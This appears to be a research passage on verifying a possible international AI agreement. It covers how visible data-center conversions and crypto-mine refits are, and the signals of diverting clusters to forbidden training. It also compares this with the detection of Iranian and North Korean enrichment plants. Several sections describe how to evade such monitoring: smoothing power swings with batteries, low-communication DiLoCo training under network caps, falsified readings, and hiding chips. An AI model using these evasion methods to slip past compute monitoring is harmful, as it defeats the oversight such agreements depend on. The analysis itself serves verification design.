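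### Which work was still visible?

CoStar said the first Colossus building looked from the outside like little more than a typical warehouse. The equipment around it is far more distinctive. In an image from 19 October 2025, the Federation of American Scientists identified three substations, 12 gas turbines, rows of backup generators, cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, but the image is from more than a year after the launch. The table separates what the factory already had from what xAI and the utility added, and shows which additions could have given a warning.

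| Part | Already there | Added | Visible before September 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Complete factory | Interior work | No, apart from trucks and workers |
| Grid supply | 8 MW substation | Circuit breakers, then two large substations | Breakers barely; large substations finished later |
| On-site power | Not known | At least 18 turbines, later 35 | Yes, from June |
| Cooling | A cooling tower | More cooling equipment, including chillers | Probably some of it |
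| Water and gas | 20-inch water main, 16-inch gas main | A larger gas connection | Only while crews were digging |
| Batteries | Not known | 150 MW, in place by May 2025 | Probably not |
| Network | None for AI | Switches and optical cable | No |

The turbines were the best early sign because an appliance factory has no obvious use for 100 MW. But the industrial park also contains a steel mill and a TVA gas power plant, so heavy equipment and construction traffic would not have looked out of place.

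Almost everything a satellite could see at Colossus was added because the former Electrolux factory had too little power and cooling. The factory's "heavy" electrical feeds supplied about one nineteenth of the 150 MW that xAI first requested. A state that started with a better-supplied site could skip most of the visible work.

### What changes when the site already has power?

Cryptocurrency mines are the obvious candidates for conversion. The 137 US mines in the earlier government count average 75 MW each. With chips like those at Abilene, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about a fifth of the power the largest mine can draw. The mine's owner could convert part of the site and keep mining in the rest, and total electricity use would barely change.

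A cryptocurrency mine already has a large substation and some form of cooling, and both would appear in images taken years before anyone thought of installing AI chips. Backup generators may never appear, since some AI data centers have few of them. A monitor therefore has to compare images from different dates to identify a refit.

Three things usually have to change:

- **Cooling.** Many mines cool their machines by blowing outside air through the building. Modern AI racks need liquid cooling, with pipes indoors and chillers or similar units outdoors. The outdoor units are the part a satellite is most likely to catch.
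- **Power distribution.** The substation can stay, but electricians have to bring far more power to each rack. At 100 kilowatts or more per rack, the whole cluster would fit into about 800 racks. This work is indoors.
- **Network.** Mining machines work independently and need little more than an internet connection. An AI cluster needs switches and optical cable between all its racks, also indoors.

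An owner could avoid some of the new cooling by using older, less dense hardware. Putting 12,500 servers with eight H100s each in separate racks would keep the heat in each rack low enough for air cooling. They would take up far more floor space, and many would be too far apart for the shorter optical cables. That would make the network more expensive and harder to build, though probably not impossible.

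A former aluminium smelter falls between a conversion and a refit. Its grid connection may be large enough that the owner would not need turbines, but its halls were not built to cool computers. The owner would still have to install nearly all the cooling equipment, so more of the work would be visible.

### Can heat or electricity use reveal a refit?

Thermal images could help a monitor notice when part of a Bitcoin mine changes. SatVu's image of the mine in Rockdale shows heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards. The company says it shows which parts of the site are running and which are dormant (Lagonsin (2026), in *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*). During a refit, a hall should go cold when workers remove the mining machines and warm up again when the AI chips start.

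That pattern would be weak evidence by itself. Miners also switch machines off when electricity is expensive or Bitcoin is cheap, and an owner who replaced the machines in small batches might never leave a whole hall cold. A single image like the one of Rockdale can only serve as a baseline for detecting changes in later images.

Electricity use might offer a better clue. In an August 2024 interview, Musk said that training caused sudden swings of 10 to 20 MW, which disturbed the electrical system. Mining machines draw fairly steady power while they run, so a utility that recorded a mine's demand second by second might notice if part of the mine switched to training. However, batteries can smooth out such swings, and xAI now has 150 MW of them at Colossus. An owner could also install them to hide a refit, although large batteries usually stand outdoors, where they would be visible.

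Watching the known mines would be cheap. At the $200 paid for a sharp image of Abilene, monthly images of all 137 US mines would cost about $330,000 a year. They would probably show new chillers within weeks of installation. The monitor would then have to find out whether the chillers were for AI chips, other computers or cooling the mine more efficiently, which would likely require an inspection.

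### How much time does reuse save?

A builder who reuses a factory skips the roughly seven months that Abilene's first shell took. Fitting out the building at Abilene's pace would take about nine months, close to the time Colossus 2 took. The first Colossus was three to five months faster than that because xAI worked unusually fast and ran on temporary turbines before the permanent power supply was ready. Another builder could use the same methods on cleared land, but would still have to put up a shell.

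The evidence for how long a refit takes is weaker. Rack installation at Abilene's first building took three months, which suggests a minimum for a cluster of that size. Colossus took five to six months in a building that lacked most of the power it needed, so an equally determined owner of a mine that already has enough power should not need longer. Three to six months is therefore a reasonable planning range, but it is based on other kinds of site, not on measured refits. Commercial owners, who have to negotiate with tenants and lenders, may well take longer.

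| Route | Time to a large running cluster | Saving compared with 16 months | Outdoor work that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion: Colossus 1 | 4 to 6 months | 10 to 12 months | Turbines or substation, cooling |
| Conversion: Colossus 2 | Under 8 months | More than 8 months | Turbines, possibly on another site, and cooling |
| Refit of a mine | 3 to 6 months (estimate) | 10 to 13 months | Some cooling, perhaps generators or batteries |

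On these figures, a refit is not much faster than a conversion by a builder as quick as xAI. Its main advantage to a violator is that it is easier to hide, because it needs no new power supply or utility request. Colossus needed both, and its new power supply gave outsiders their clearest view of the project.

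## What shows from outside when a running AI cluster is switched to forbidden work?

When an operator switches a running cluster from serving customers to training a forbidden model, nothing outside the building has to change. Outsiders might detect a few signs, such as a change in how the site draws power, but only after the forbidden work has begun. They therefore get no advance warning unless an agreement provides for it, for example by requiring operators to remove network equipment that large-scale training needs.

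### From serving to training

Serving, which engineers call inference, means running a finished model to answer users' requests. The operator loads each copy of the model onto a group of chips, from a few to perhaps a few hundred. Each copy handles its own requests, so little data needs to pass between copies.

Training also uses many copies of a model, but they must stay identical. Each copy processes different data and calculates how the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, should change. The copies then exchange these corrections, called gradients, and average them before the next step.

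*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the traffic from training and serving DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. During training, each copy of the model has to send and receive about 1.3 terabytes of gradients at every step, or roughly 270 gigabytes per second if a step takes ten seconds. A rack of 72 chips serving the model needs only about 1.4 megabytes per second, because little more than text goes in and out.

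To make the switch, the operator stops the serving program on some racks and assigns them to a training job in the scheduling software. Engineers then load the training data and the starting model. They may also have to change network settings or repair links whose faults didn't matter for serving. At Colossus, training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, including time spent installing racks. Switching a cluster that already works should be quicker, probably taking hours or days.

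Switching a cluster to forbidden work is harder if the owner built it only for serving and never installed a fast network between the racks. Control of the chips can also limit switching. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that the model's developer may be unable to move those chips to research. The cloud company presumably could. A monitor therefore needs to know both who owns a cluster and who can start jobs on it.

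### Colossus 1 gets a new user

xAI built the Colossus 1 cluster in Memphis to train its Grok models. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it would use all of the site's computing capacity. Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that the deal covered more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 MW, available within the month. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX’s Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to use them to answer requests from paying Claude subscribers. The cluster was therefore due to switch from training to serving, under another company's software, in a few weeks.

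SpaceX, by then xAI's owner, disclosed the terms when it filed to sell shares to the public. Anthropic would pay a lower fee in May and June while its capacity grew, then $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either company could end the deal with 90 days' notice (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026)). The agreements also cover capacity at Colossus 2, where SpaceX was then training Grok 5, according to a passage of the filing that Willison (2026) quotes.

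Another tenant, the startup Reflection AI, agreed in June to pay $150 million a month through 2029, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*. It would get capacity at Colossus 2 from 1 July, little more than a week after the announcement (Hürriyet Daily News' *SpaceX inks data center deal with startup Reflection AI*). Several companies can therefore run chips in the same complex, and a satellite image can't show which racks belong to whom.

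Some clusters are poorly suited to some jobs. SpaceX had struggled with network delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers, according to a Bloomberg report retold by Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. Those problems made the site less useful for Grok, but because they came from linking it to other sites, Colossus 1 may still have been able to train a model by itself.

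Epoch AI's history of the site records large outdoor changes, but they had little to do with the change of user. In February 2026, three months before the lease, analysts saw that workers had disconnected or removed all the air-cooled chillers, leaving only the cooling towers, and that a third substation looked complete. For 1 June, Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic has started using the cluster, because the announcement had promised access in May. Its estimates of 276,000 H100-equivalents and 340 MW of IT power are the same before and after that date. Analysts evidently saw nothing that made them revise the numbers, but they don't remeasure a site every month, so something outside may have changed.

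Epoch AI often has to rely on such reports to work out who uses a site. It presumes that Anthropic is the only or main user of New Carlisle because many reports say Amazon built the campus for Anthropic. Epoch AI also thinks Anthropic is likely the only user of an Amazon site in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100-equivalents, citing at least one industry analyst, but considers this less obvious.

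Even a company's total capacity can be uncertain. In a memo to investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of its own. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's capacity at between 1.0 and 1.9 GW. An outsider relying on a range that wide could not tell if a developer moved a tenth of its chips to other work.

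The public learned of the Memphis leases because the companies announced them and SpaceX was preparing to sell shares. A company that moves its own chips from one job to another has no contract to sign or announce. The 90-day notice period doesn't provide warning of a switch either, because it applies to ending the lease, and a tenant can start a different job at any time during the lease. At 40 percent of peak speed, a cluster the size of Colossus 1 would pass 10²⁷ operations in about 53 days.

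### What could an outsider still notice?

The table lists the signs that diversion might leave outside the building.

| Signal | What a switch to training might change | Who could observe it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power swings | Demand rises and falls every few seconds | Utility or grid operator with fast meters | Permitted training |
| Daily rhythm | Demand no longer follows users' waking hours | Utility with hourly readings | Overnight jobs, users in many time zones |
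| Total heat | Perhaps slightly more | Owners of thermal satellites | More customers, hot weather |
| Customer service | Tighter usage limits, slower answers | Any customer | Demand growing faster than supply |

A site's power use swings during training because the chips work in sync. They all calculate at the same time, then many wait while the gradients travel across the network, and power use drops until the next step begins. Copies of a model that serve users work independently, so their swings largely cancel out. Neither a meter that stores 15-minute averages nor a satellite would detect swings like the 10 to 20 MW ones that Musk described at Colossus.

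An operator could smooth the swings in power use with batteries or by having the chips run useless calculations while they wait. Utilities have good reason to demand such measures, so a smooth power curve wouldn't be suspicious.

The daily rhythm is harder to disguise with batteries, which would have to store hours of power instead of seconds. However, a company can fill quiet nights with permitted research or with jobs whose customers don't need an immediate answer. Its power use would then already be flat before any diversion. A violator could also divert chips that were already doing permitted training, in which case the swings and the rhythm might not change.

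Heat is the weakest of these signals. Nearly all the electricity becomes heat whichever program is running, so a busy serving cluster and a training cluster look much the same on a thermal camera. If an agreement allows serving, a monitor would also expect the building to give off heat.

Customers may be better placed than satellites to notice a large diversion. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic raised usage limits for Claude when it leased Colossus 1. A company that took a cluster of that size away from its customers might have to lower their limits. But it could take chips from research instead. According to Epoch AI, most of Anthropic's computing spending in 2025 went to research and training. A developer that split its spending similarly could divert a great deal of computing before any subscriber noticed.

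Reinforcement learning is harder to detect from outside. In this training, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is the same work as serving users. The chips that generate them don't need to be synchronised, so they should cause smaller swings than ordinary training. A developer could even mix them with chips that serve real customers. The cluster might still lack a daily rhythm, but so would one running permitted jobs around the clock.

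Confirming a signal also takes time. A utility would need several days of data to establish that a daily rhythm had disappeared, but a cluster the size of Colossus 1 could pass a limit of 10²⁴ operations in little over an hour. On-site inspectors or chips that report their own use might reveal the change sooner because they would provide information from inside the data center.

*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a fast response to late detection. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly. The United States puts nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, and American chips stop working unless they keep receiving coded messages from China. If China detects a violation, it stops the messages and destroys the data centers. China's own data centers are in Canada under the same arrangement. Forethought's *Plan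 A’s problem with dry tinder* lists quick and reliable detection of violations as the first challenge for this plan. Under Plan A the world keeps building data centers during the agreement, so if the agreement fails, far more computing power can be switched to forbidden work than at the start.

### Moving chips out of a declared site

A state could also move chips from known sites to one it hasn't declared. This leaves more traces, because the chips have to travel and the new site needs power and cooling. The state has to refit, convert or construct a building for them, and the monitor gets whatever warning that route allows. But if the building was ready beforehand, the 19 days at Colossus suggest that training could start within a few weeks of the first delivery.

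Removing chips from a declared site would also reduce its power demand. Taking 100,000 H100-equivalents out of Abilene would cut its IT power by about 81 MW, which a utility would almost certainly notice. Taking half a percent of the site's chips would cut it by about 4 MW, less than the swings Musk described. A state with many large sites could take a small share of the chips from each and report them as broken. Inspectors would notice only if they counted the chips or checked that each one still responds.

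The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how many chips a state could hide. A reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, a project member's post, quotes the main result. A competent Chinese effort that began a year before the agreement could obtain 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The range is an 80 percent confidence interval and assumes the American government carries out the plan's policies competently.

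*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, gives the median as about 0.5 percent. The discussion under the other post gives it as 1.5 million H100-equivalents. In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project is smaller, with about 500,000 out of some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The two medians don't match exactly, since 1.5 million is 0.75 percent of 200 million, but they would if the median refers to a later date, when the world has about 300 million.

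Even the smaller project, at 500,000 H100-equivalents, would equal five clusters of 100,000. With chips like those at Abilene, it would need about 400 MW of IT power, and the larger project, at 1.5 million, would need about 1.2 GW. Newer chips would need less power. A state would probably spread the chips over several sites, but each site would have to go undetected in a search for undeclared data centers.

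We can infer little from these estimates about theft from a site that inspectors already monitor. The hypothetical effort starts a year before the agreement, when nobody is counting chips at declared sites, and the percentages refer to what the state holds when the agreement begins. Taking chips out of a monitored building later should be harder. It is therefore more urgent to make a reliable list of chips before a state has time to hide them.

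Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) forecasts that the two governments, if they cooperated, could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips using sales records from chip designers and manufacturers. They would then move the chips to licensed data centers. Researchers using public information can so far trace a little over three-quarters of the chips produced.

The estimates also separate two chances to detect the project. The percentages concern detection while the state is acquiring the chips. The figure of 1.5 million H100-equivalents is the project's size before accounting for the chance that someone finds it later through its power use, staff or purchases. The scenario's authors think other governments would very likely find a project of that size eventually. They are more confident that none could stay hidden until 2040, by which time they expect reliable lie detectors and better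 ways to verify what chips are doing.

There may be a lot of time for this later search. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a country training a military AI on the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because having so few chips would slow its progress. Yet *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one co-author, still puts the risk that a hidden project overtakes the agreement, or comes close enough to force the other side to act, at around 20 percent. Members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about hidden projects while writing the scenario, and they say they are still substantially uncertain.

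The required precision also rises as the world builds more chips. To rule out a hidden stock of 500,000 H100-equivalents, a monitor has to account for 97.5 percent of a world total of 20 million, but 99.75 percent of a total of 200 million.

### Can an agreement create a delay?

An agreement could slow diversion by requiring changes to clusters in advance. Training sends far more data between racks than serving does, so one option is to remove the fast network that connects them, as the AI Futures Project proposes for Plan A. Each rack would keep its slower connection for prompts and answers, and an operator who wanted to train a large model would first have to reinstall the fast network. The slower connection also needs a strict speed limit, or it could carry a good deal of training traffic.

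In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested whether such a limit could separate training from serving. They used two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each and recorded the traffic between them. The training runs adjusted existing language models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the serving runs generated text, images and short videos.

| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second, sustained |
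| Low-communication training | Mostly none, with bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second |
| Text generation | About 10 kilobytes per second |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second |
| Video generation | Less than 1 megabyte per second, with long pauses |

A threshold of 1 megabyte per second separated all the training from all the serving, except that loading a model onto the chips before serving also exceeds it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts, or sending each model through a server that the inspectors trust.

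The low-communication run was an attempt to evade detection. It used DiLoCo, in which each server trains its own copy of the model and the copies exchange updates only occasionally, here every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitoring software still detected the exchanges because they produced bursts of traffic far above the threshold.

Noticing the bursts is easier than preventing the training. At full speed, the ordinary run would have exchanged its data in perhaps an hour and a half. If the connection were limited to 1 megabyte per second, the ordinary run would need about four months and the low-communication run about 28 hours. The evasion therefore reduces the slowdown in data exchange from roughly 2,000 times to roughly 20.

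Larger models have the same weakness. Suppose a state wants to train a trillion-parameter model and each rack can send 10 megabytes per second. At one byte per parameter, exchanging the gradients once would take about 28 hours, while the calculation for each step would take ten seconds, so ordinary training would be impractical. But the developers of Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, compressed their updates by a factor of 146 and exchanged them only every 30 steps. With the same method, the trillion-parameter model would need about 46 minutes of sending for every 5 minutes of calculation, so training would take only about ten times as long as the calculation alone.

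A tighter limit would help, but it can't go much lower without affecting customers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a busy rack needs about 1.4 megabytes per second for text alone, and images would need more. A limit of 2 megabytes per second would slow the low-communication run by a factor of nearly fifty. It is unclear whether the method would work that well at full scale, because Covenant-72B's developers used about 20 copies of the model and a large data center would need thousands.

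A tenfold slowdown is still useful, because a cluster the size of Colossus 1 would take about a year and a half to pass 10²⁷ operations instead of 53 days. But declared chips far outnumber hidden ones. If half a percent of the world's chips are hidden, the declared chips would still have about twenty times as much training capacity as the hidden ones, even when slowed tenfold. The limit would have to slow the declared chips by a factor of about 200 to reduce their capacity to that of the hidden chips.

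Network limits would hardly slow some forbidden work. A single rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips equals about 180 H100s and can train a small model without sending anything to another rack. It would pass 10²⁴ operations in about 80 days, so network limits can't enforce a ceiling that low. They also can't show whether a model that is only generating text is permitted or forbidden.

Reinforcement learning could fall into the same gap, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test it. A state could generate the model's attempts at tasks on declared racks, where the traffic would look like serving, and do the much smaller job of updating the model on a hidden cluster. It would then have to send the updated model back to the racks repeatedly, and at 10 megabytes per second, a trillion-parameter model takes about 28 hours to load. But a state that changed only a small part of the model each time could send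 much less. Limits therefore have to cover data coming into a rack as well as data going out, and any exception for loading models needs close supervision.

The tested system would also be easy to cheat, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge. It ran as software on the operator's own computers, so the operator could falsify the readings. The test used four chips, a very small sample for judging a data center with 100,000. The experiment supports the idea that training and serving look different on a network, but it doesn't show that a government couldn't disguise one as the other.

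Physically removing the network is harder to fake than a software limit, and it is the part of the proposal that could give warning before large-scale training starts. At the ratio in Teague and colleagues' reference design, 100,000 chips would need more than 3,500 switches, plus the optical cable to connect them. Inspectors inside the building, or people monitoring cameras there, would easily notice this equipment being reinstalled, but satellite images would show little more than delivery trucks.

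The delay this would create depends on where the equipment goes. If the switches sit in a storeroom next door, a well-prepared crew might reconnect the racks in a few weeks, judging by how quickly xAI installed its first racks. If the state has to buy new switches, reconnecting will take longer, and the suppliers will know about the order. An agreement that relies on this delay would therefore have to track switches and optical cable as well as chips.

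## What does the nuclear record show about new and converted sites?

Governments and inspectors have searched for secret nuclear plants for decades, and official reports now give fairly good dates for several of those searches. Three sites in Iran and North Korea became public knowledge between seven months and more than three years after work on them began. The most worrying case for an AI agreement is Yongbyon in North Korea, where engineers fitted a plant into an existing building and, by their own account, finished it before outsiders knew it was there.

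All three sites are for enriching uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope used in most reactors and uranium bombs. Centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium gas at high speed, raise that share as the gas passes through connected groups of them, called cascades. Most reactor fuel needs less than 5 percent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, treats uranium with 20 percent or more as usable in a weapon. The same centrifuges can make either, so the equipment alone doesn't show what a plant is for.

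### Breakout and its covert counterpart

In a nuclear breakout, a state uses its declared enrichment plants to make bomb material, either openly after expelling the inspectors or too quickly for anyone to stop it. The covert version, sometimes called sneakout, uses plants that the state has never reported. Diverting a running AI cluster resembles breakout, and secretly building, converting or refitting a site resembles sneakout.

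American officials expected Iran to prefer secrecy. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), one of them explained that inspectors at Iran's declared plant would notice any weapons-grade production, and that expelling them would make Iran's intentions obvious. A hidden plant was the better option, so intelligence services looked for one. In June 2025, after American and Israeli strikes on Iran, the nonproliferation expert Jeffrey Lewis similarly called stealth more important than speed, according to Salem (2025), in *Analyst*.

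### Detection goals in months

The IAEA plans its inspections of declared material around the time a state would need to turn that material into a bomb. It starts from a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that could be enough for one weapon. It then estimates the conversion time, the time needed to make the material into finished metal parts. The table lists these figures beside the detection goals in the IAEA's 2001 glossary.

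| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in compounds such as oxides | The same | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | The same | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

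The goal is the longest time that should pass between a diversion and its discovery, and it determines how often inspectors visit. They need to check a stock of plutonium metal about once a month, but can go up to a year between checks of low-enriched uranium.

The IAEA's conversion times assume that the state already has every workshop it needs, has rehearsed with substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. Even so, the one-month detection goal is longer than the conversion times it is based on. An inspector who only just met the goal could discover missing plutonium metal about three weeks after the state had finished turning it into bomb parts, although the state would still have to assemble the weapon.

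The Agency has since moved away from uniform goals. Its newer glossary, IAEA (2022), keeps the same conversion times but describes a separate inspection plan for each state, based on the ways that state could plausibly obtain weapons material.

These goals don't help with a plant that inspectors don't know about, because the goals run from the day material leaves a declared stock. A secret plant might have its own supply of uranium.

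### Natanz

Iran began building two enrichment plants near Natanz in 2001, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004). One was a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges, and the other was the main plant, for more than 50,000. The Carnegie Endowment (2003), a think tank, put the start of construction in 2000.

Intelligence services noticed the work at Natanz well before the public did. Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), a blog post by Lewis, quotes a December 2002 article by the journalist Mark Hibbs. Hibbs reported that American analysts had grown steadily more suspicious for about a year because of sharp reconnaissance images and Iran's purchases. Around mid-2002, the IAEA received the site's coordinates from the American findings and began studying commercial satellite photographs.

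The public heard about Natanz on 14 August 2002, when an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, named it at a press conference in Washington, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012). Lewis argues that the group, which many accounts credit with discovering the site, was passing on leaked information. Lewis also notes that the group wrongly described Natanz as a site for producing nuclear fuel.

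The public learned the site's purpose four months later. David Albright and Corey Hinderstein, of the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), used the rough location the group had given to find a satellite image from 16 September. They published their findings on 12 December in *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2002).

The September image showed two halls with very thick walls, each about 190 by 170 metres, sunk into the ground. *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2003) reports that a smaller building beside them had a nearly complete roof by February 2003. The US State Department said in December 2002 that Iran was already covering some structures with earth. As with a data center's foundations, the most informative images came from the short period before the builders covered their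 work.

The public delay would be somewhat shorter today. Sharp commercial satellite images had gone on sale only in 2000. Deccan Herald's *Iran is moving key facility at nuclear site underground, satellite images show* reports that analysts had to find Natanz on Persian maps in the Library of Congress, fax an order and wait weeks for a CD.

Iran declared both plants when IAEA officials visited on 21 and 22 February 2003, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). On 25 June, ten months after the press conference, technicians fed uranium gas into the first centrifuge of the pilot plant. The main plant started in February 2007. Iran suspended some of its enrichment work in between, so the four and a half years from exposure to operation are not a reliable measure of how fast Iran could have built the main plant.

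### Fordow

Iran's other enrichment site, Fordow, lies inside a mountain near the city of Qom. The enrichment plant is harder to date because it was added to an existing site. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009) describes satellite images that show construction between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. Iran told the IAEA that the site was one of several emergency centers it had prepared in case of military attack. Iran said its nuclear agency took the site over in the second half of 2007 and only then began building a backup for Natanz.

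ISIS's *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* puts the start of construction between 10 June 2006 and 17 June 2007, and suggests that Iran may have picked an existing tunnel on a military base. If so, Fordow was partly a conversion, and the tunnel entrances in images from 2004 and 2005 were not yet related to enrichment.

American intelligence had tracked the site since at least 2006, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., allies to press Iran for free access to facility*. An official at the White House briefing said the government had information from the very beginning that Iran intended to build a secret centrifuge plant. The government did not disclose this earlier because a site at such an early stage "could have multiple uses", and it wanted to wait until construction had made the purpose undeniable. Officials thought they had a very strong case only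 in the last few months before they went public.

The disclosure took less than a week. Iran told the IAEA about the plant in a short letter on 21 September 2009. The officials believed Iran had already found out that the plant was no longer secret. The United States, Britain and France briefed the IAEA on 24 September, and President Obama announced the plant the next day. Inspectors who visited in late October found pipes and mounting pads for about 3,000 centrifuges, but no centrifuges. They also found a building with transformers and water chillers, much like the equipment that makes data centers recognizable. Iran planned to start the plant in 2011.

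Most of the delay at Fordow was assessment time in the warning-time formula. The American government already believed the site was an enrichment plant and spent about three years gathering evidence that would convince others.

### Yongbyon

Siegfried Hecker, a nuclear scientist at Stanford University, visited North Korea's Yongbyon complex several times. In February 2008 he went through a building there where North Korea had made fuel rods for its old reactor. In April 2009 North Korea expelled international inspectors and the American technical team.

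When Hecker returned on 12 November 2010, the same building contained a modern enrichment plant. His hosts told him it had 2,000 centrifuges, and that work had begun in April 2009 and finished a few days before his visit, about 19 months later. Hecker writes in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2010) that if engineers rearranged its cascades, such a plant could produce up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for at least one weapon.

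Hecker couldn't confirm that the centrifuges were running. The reported speed surprised him, because bringing so many into full operation usually takes much longer. The dates his hosts gave may be wrong, or the engineers may have practised at another site. He worried that a second plant of the same size or larger existed elsewhere.

His visit also allows a rare comparison of new construction and conversion at the same place. North Korea had started work on a new reactor nearby on 31 July 2010. By the time Hecker arrived three and a half months later, analysts had already spotted its 40 by 50 metre construction pit in satellite images. They had missed the centrifuge plant for 19 months, even though it was in a converted building in the middle of a complex they were watching. Images showed the building's blue roof, about 120 metres long, but not what was under it.

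The comparison is imperfect because North Korea had announced that it would build a reactor and had shown the pit to another American delegation. But in Iran, too, once builders had roofed the reactor complex at Arak, the IAEA (2009) reported that it could not judge progress inside the buildings without access.

North Korea had also hinted at enrichment. In April 2009 it announced that it would make fuel for its own reactors, and in September it told the UN Security Council that its enrichment experiments had succeeded. "No one believed us when we announced this in 2009," an official told the visitors, according to the slides for Hecker's *Return trip to North Korea* (2010). Hecker had expected a few small cascades, and most other analysts had also underestimated the programme. Low expectations therefore caused part of the recognition lag at Yongbyon, and better satellites would not have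 corrected them.

### How long did exposure take?

The table's start dates come from the IAEA for Natanz, an ISIS estimate for Fordow and Hecker's hosts for Yongbyon. Hecker published his report on 20 November 2010.

| Site | Work began | First known suspicion by intelligence services | Public exposure | First operation | Start to exposure | Exposure to operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, pilot plant | 2001 | About December 2001 | August 2002 | June 2003 | 7 to 20 months | 10 months |
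| Natanz, main plant | 2001 | About December 2001 | August 2002 | February 2007 | 7 to 20 months | 54 months |
| Fordow | June 2006 to June 2007 | 2006 or earlier | September 2009 | 2011 (planned) | 27 to 39 months | 15 to 27 months |
| Yongbyon | April 2009 | None known | November 2010 | November 2010 (hosts' account) | 19 months | None |

If Carnegie's date for Natanz is right, the site was exposed after 20 to 31 months. Governments knew about Natanz roughly eight months before the public did, and about Fordow at least 33 months before. They may have known no more than the public about Yongbyon, although intelligence services don't publish everything they know.

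Both Iranian sites became known before they could operate. The Yongbyon plant became known only because North Korea chose to show it to visitors, and by then it was finished. Three sites are a small sample, and it is biased because it excludes plants that nobody has found, so the typical delay before a secret plant is discovered is probably longer than these figures suggest.

### When must a state report a new plant?

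Until 1992, the IAEA's standard rules required a state to submit the design of a new plant no later than 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so a state could build for years without telling the agency and still comply. The revised rule, modified Code 3.1, requires a report as soon as the state decides to build a plant or to modify an existing one, with more details as the design develops.

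Iran accepted the new rule on 26 February 2003, days after the IAEA's visit to Natanz, and stopped applying it in March 2007. The Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that when Fordow became public, President Ahmadinejad said Iran had to report a plant only six months before it opened. By that standard, Iran's letter of September 2009 would have been at least nine months early, since the plant was due to open in 2011.

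The IAEA held that Iran could not drop modified Code 3.1 on its own. On that reading, the letter was 21 to 27 months late even if Iran really had decided to build in the second half of 2007. The Security Council agreed with the IAEA in 2010 and told Iran to comply with the rule (UN Security Council, 2013).

American officials added that work on Fordow had started before March 2007, while Iran still accepted the rule. Satellite images can't confirm or refute this, because the ISIS range includes dates on both sides of March 2007, and the images of work in 2006 don't show whether the builders were preparing an emergency center or an enrichment plant. When a state converts an existing site, the decision that triggers the duty to report may leave no visible trace.

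The new rule starts the detection window before digging begins, instead of late in construction. Under the old rule, notice of the Natanz pilot plant was due in late December 2002, four months after the site first appeared in the news. Under the new rule, it would have been due in 2001 or earlier.

A cheating state won't send the notice, but the rule still helps because it reduces what a monitor has to prove. Under the old rule, an unreported enrichment plant was legal until six months before it received uranium, whereas the new rule makes it a violation from the first day of construction. The monitor still has to show that the building is an enrichment plant, but no longer has to show that the state is about to use it.

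An AI agreement could adopt the same rule for large data centers, but it would not be enough for fast conversions. xAI turned its Memphis factory into a large cluster in four to six months, so a report at the time of the decision might give little more notice than that. The agreement could also require a minimum delay, such as 180 days, between the report and the cluster's start, which would make a quick builder wait.

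### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

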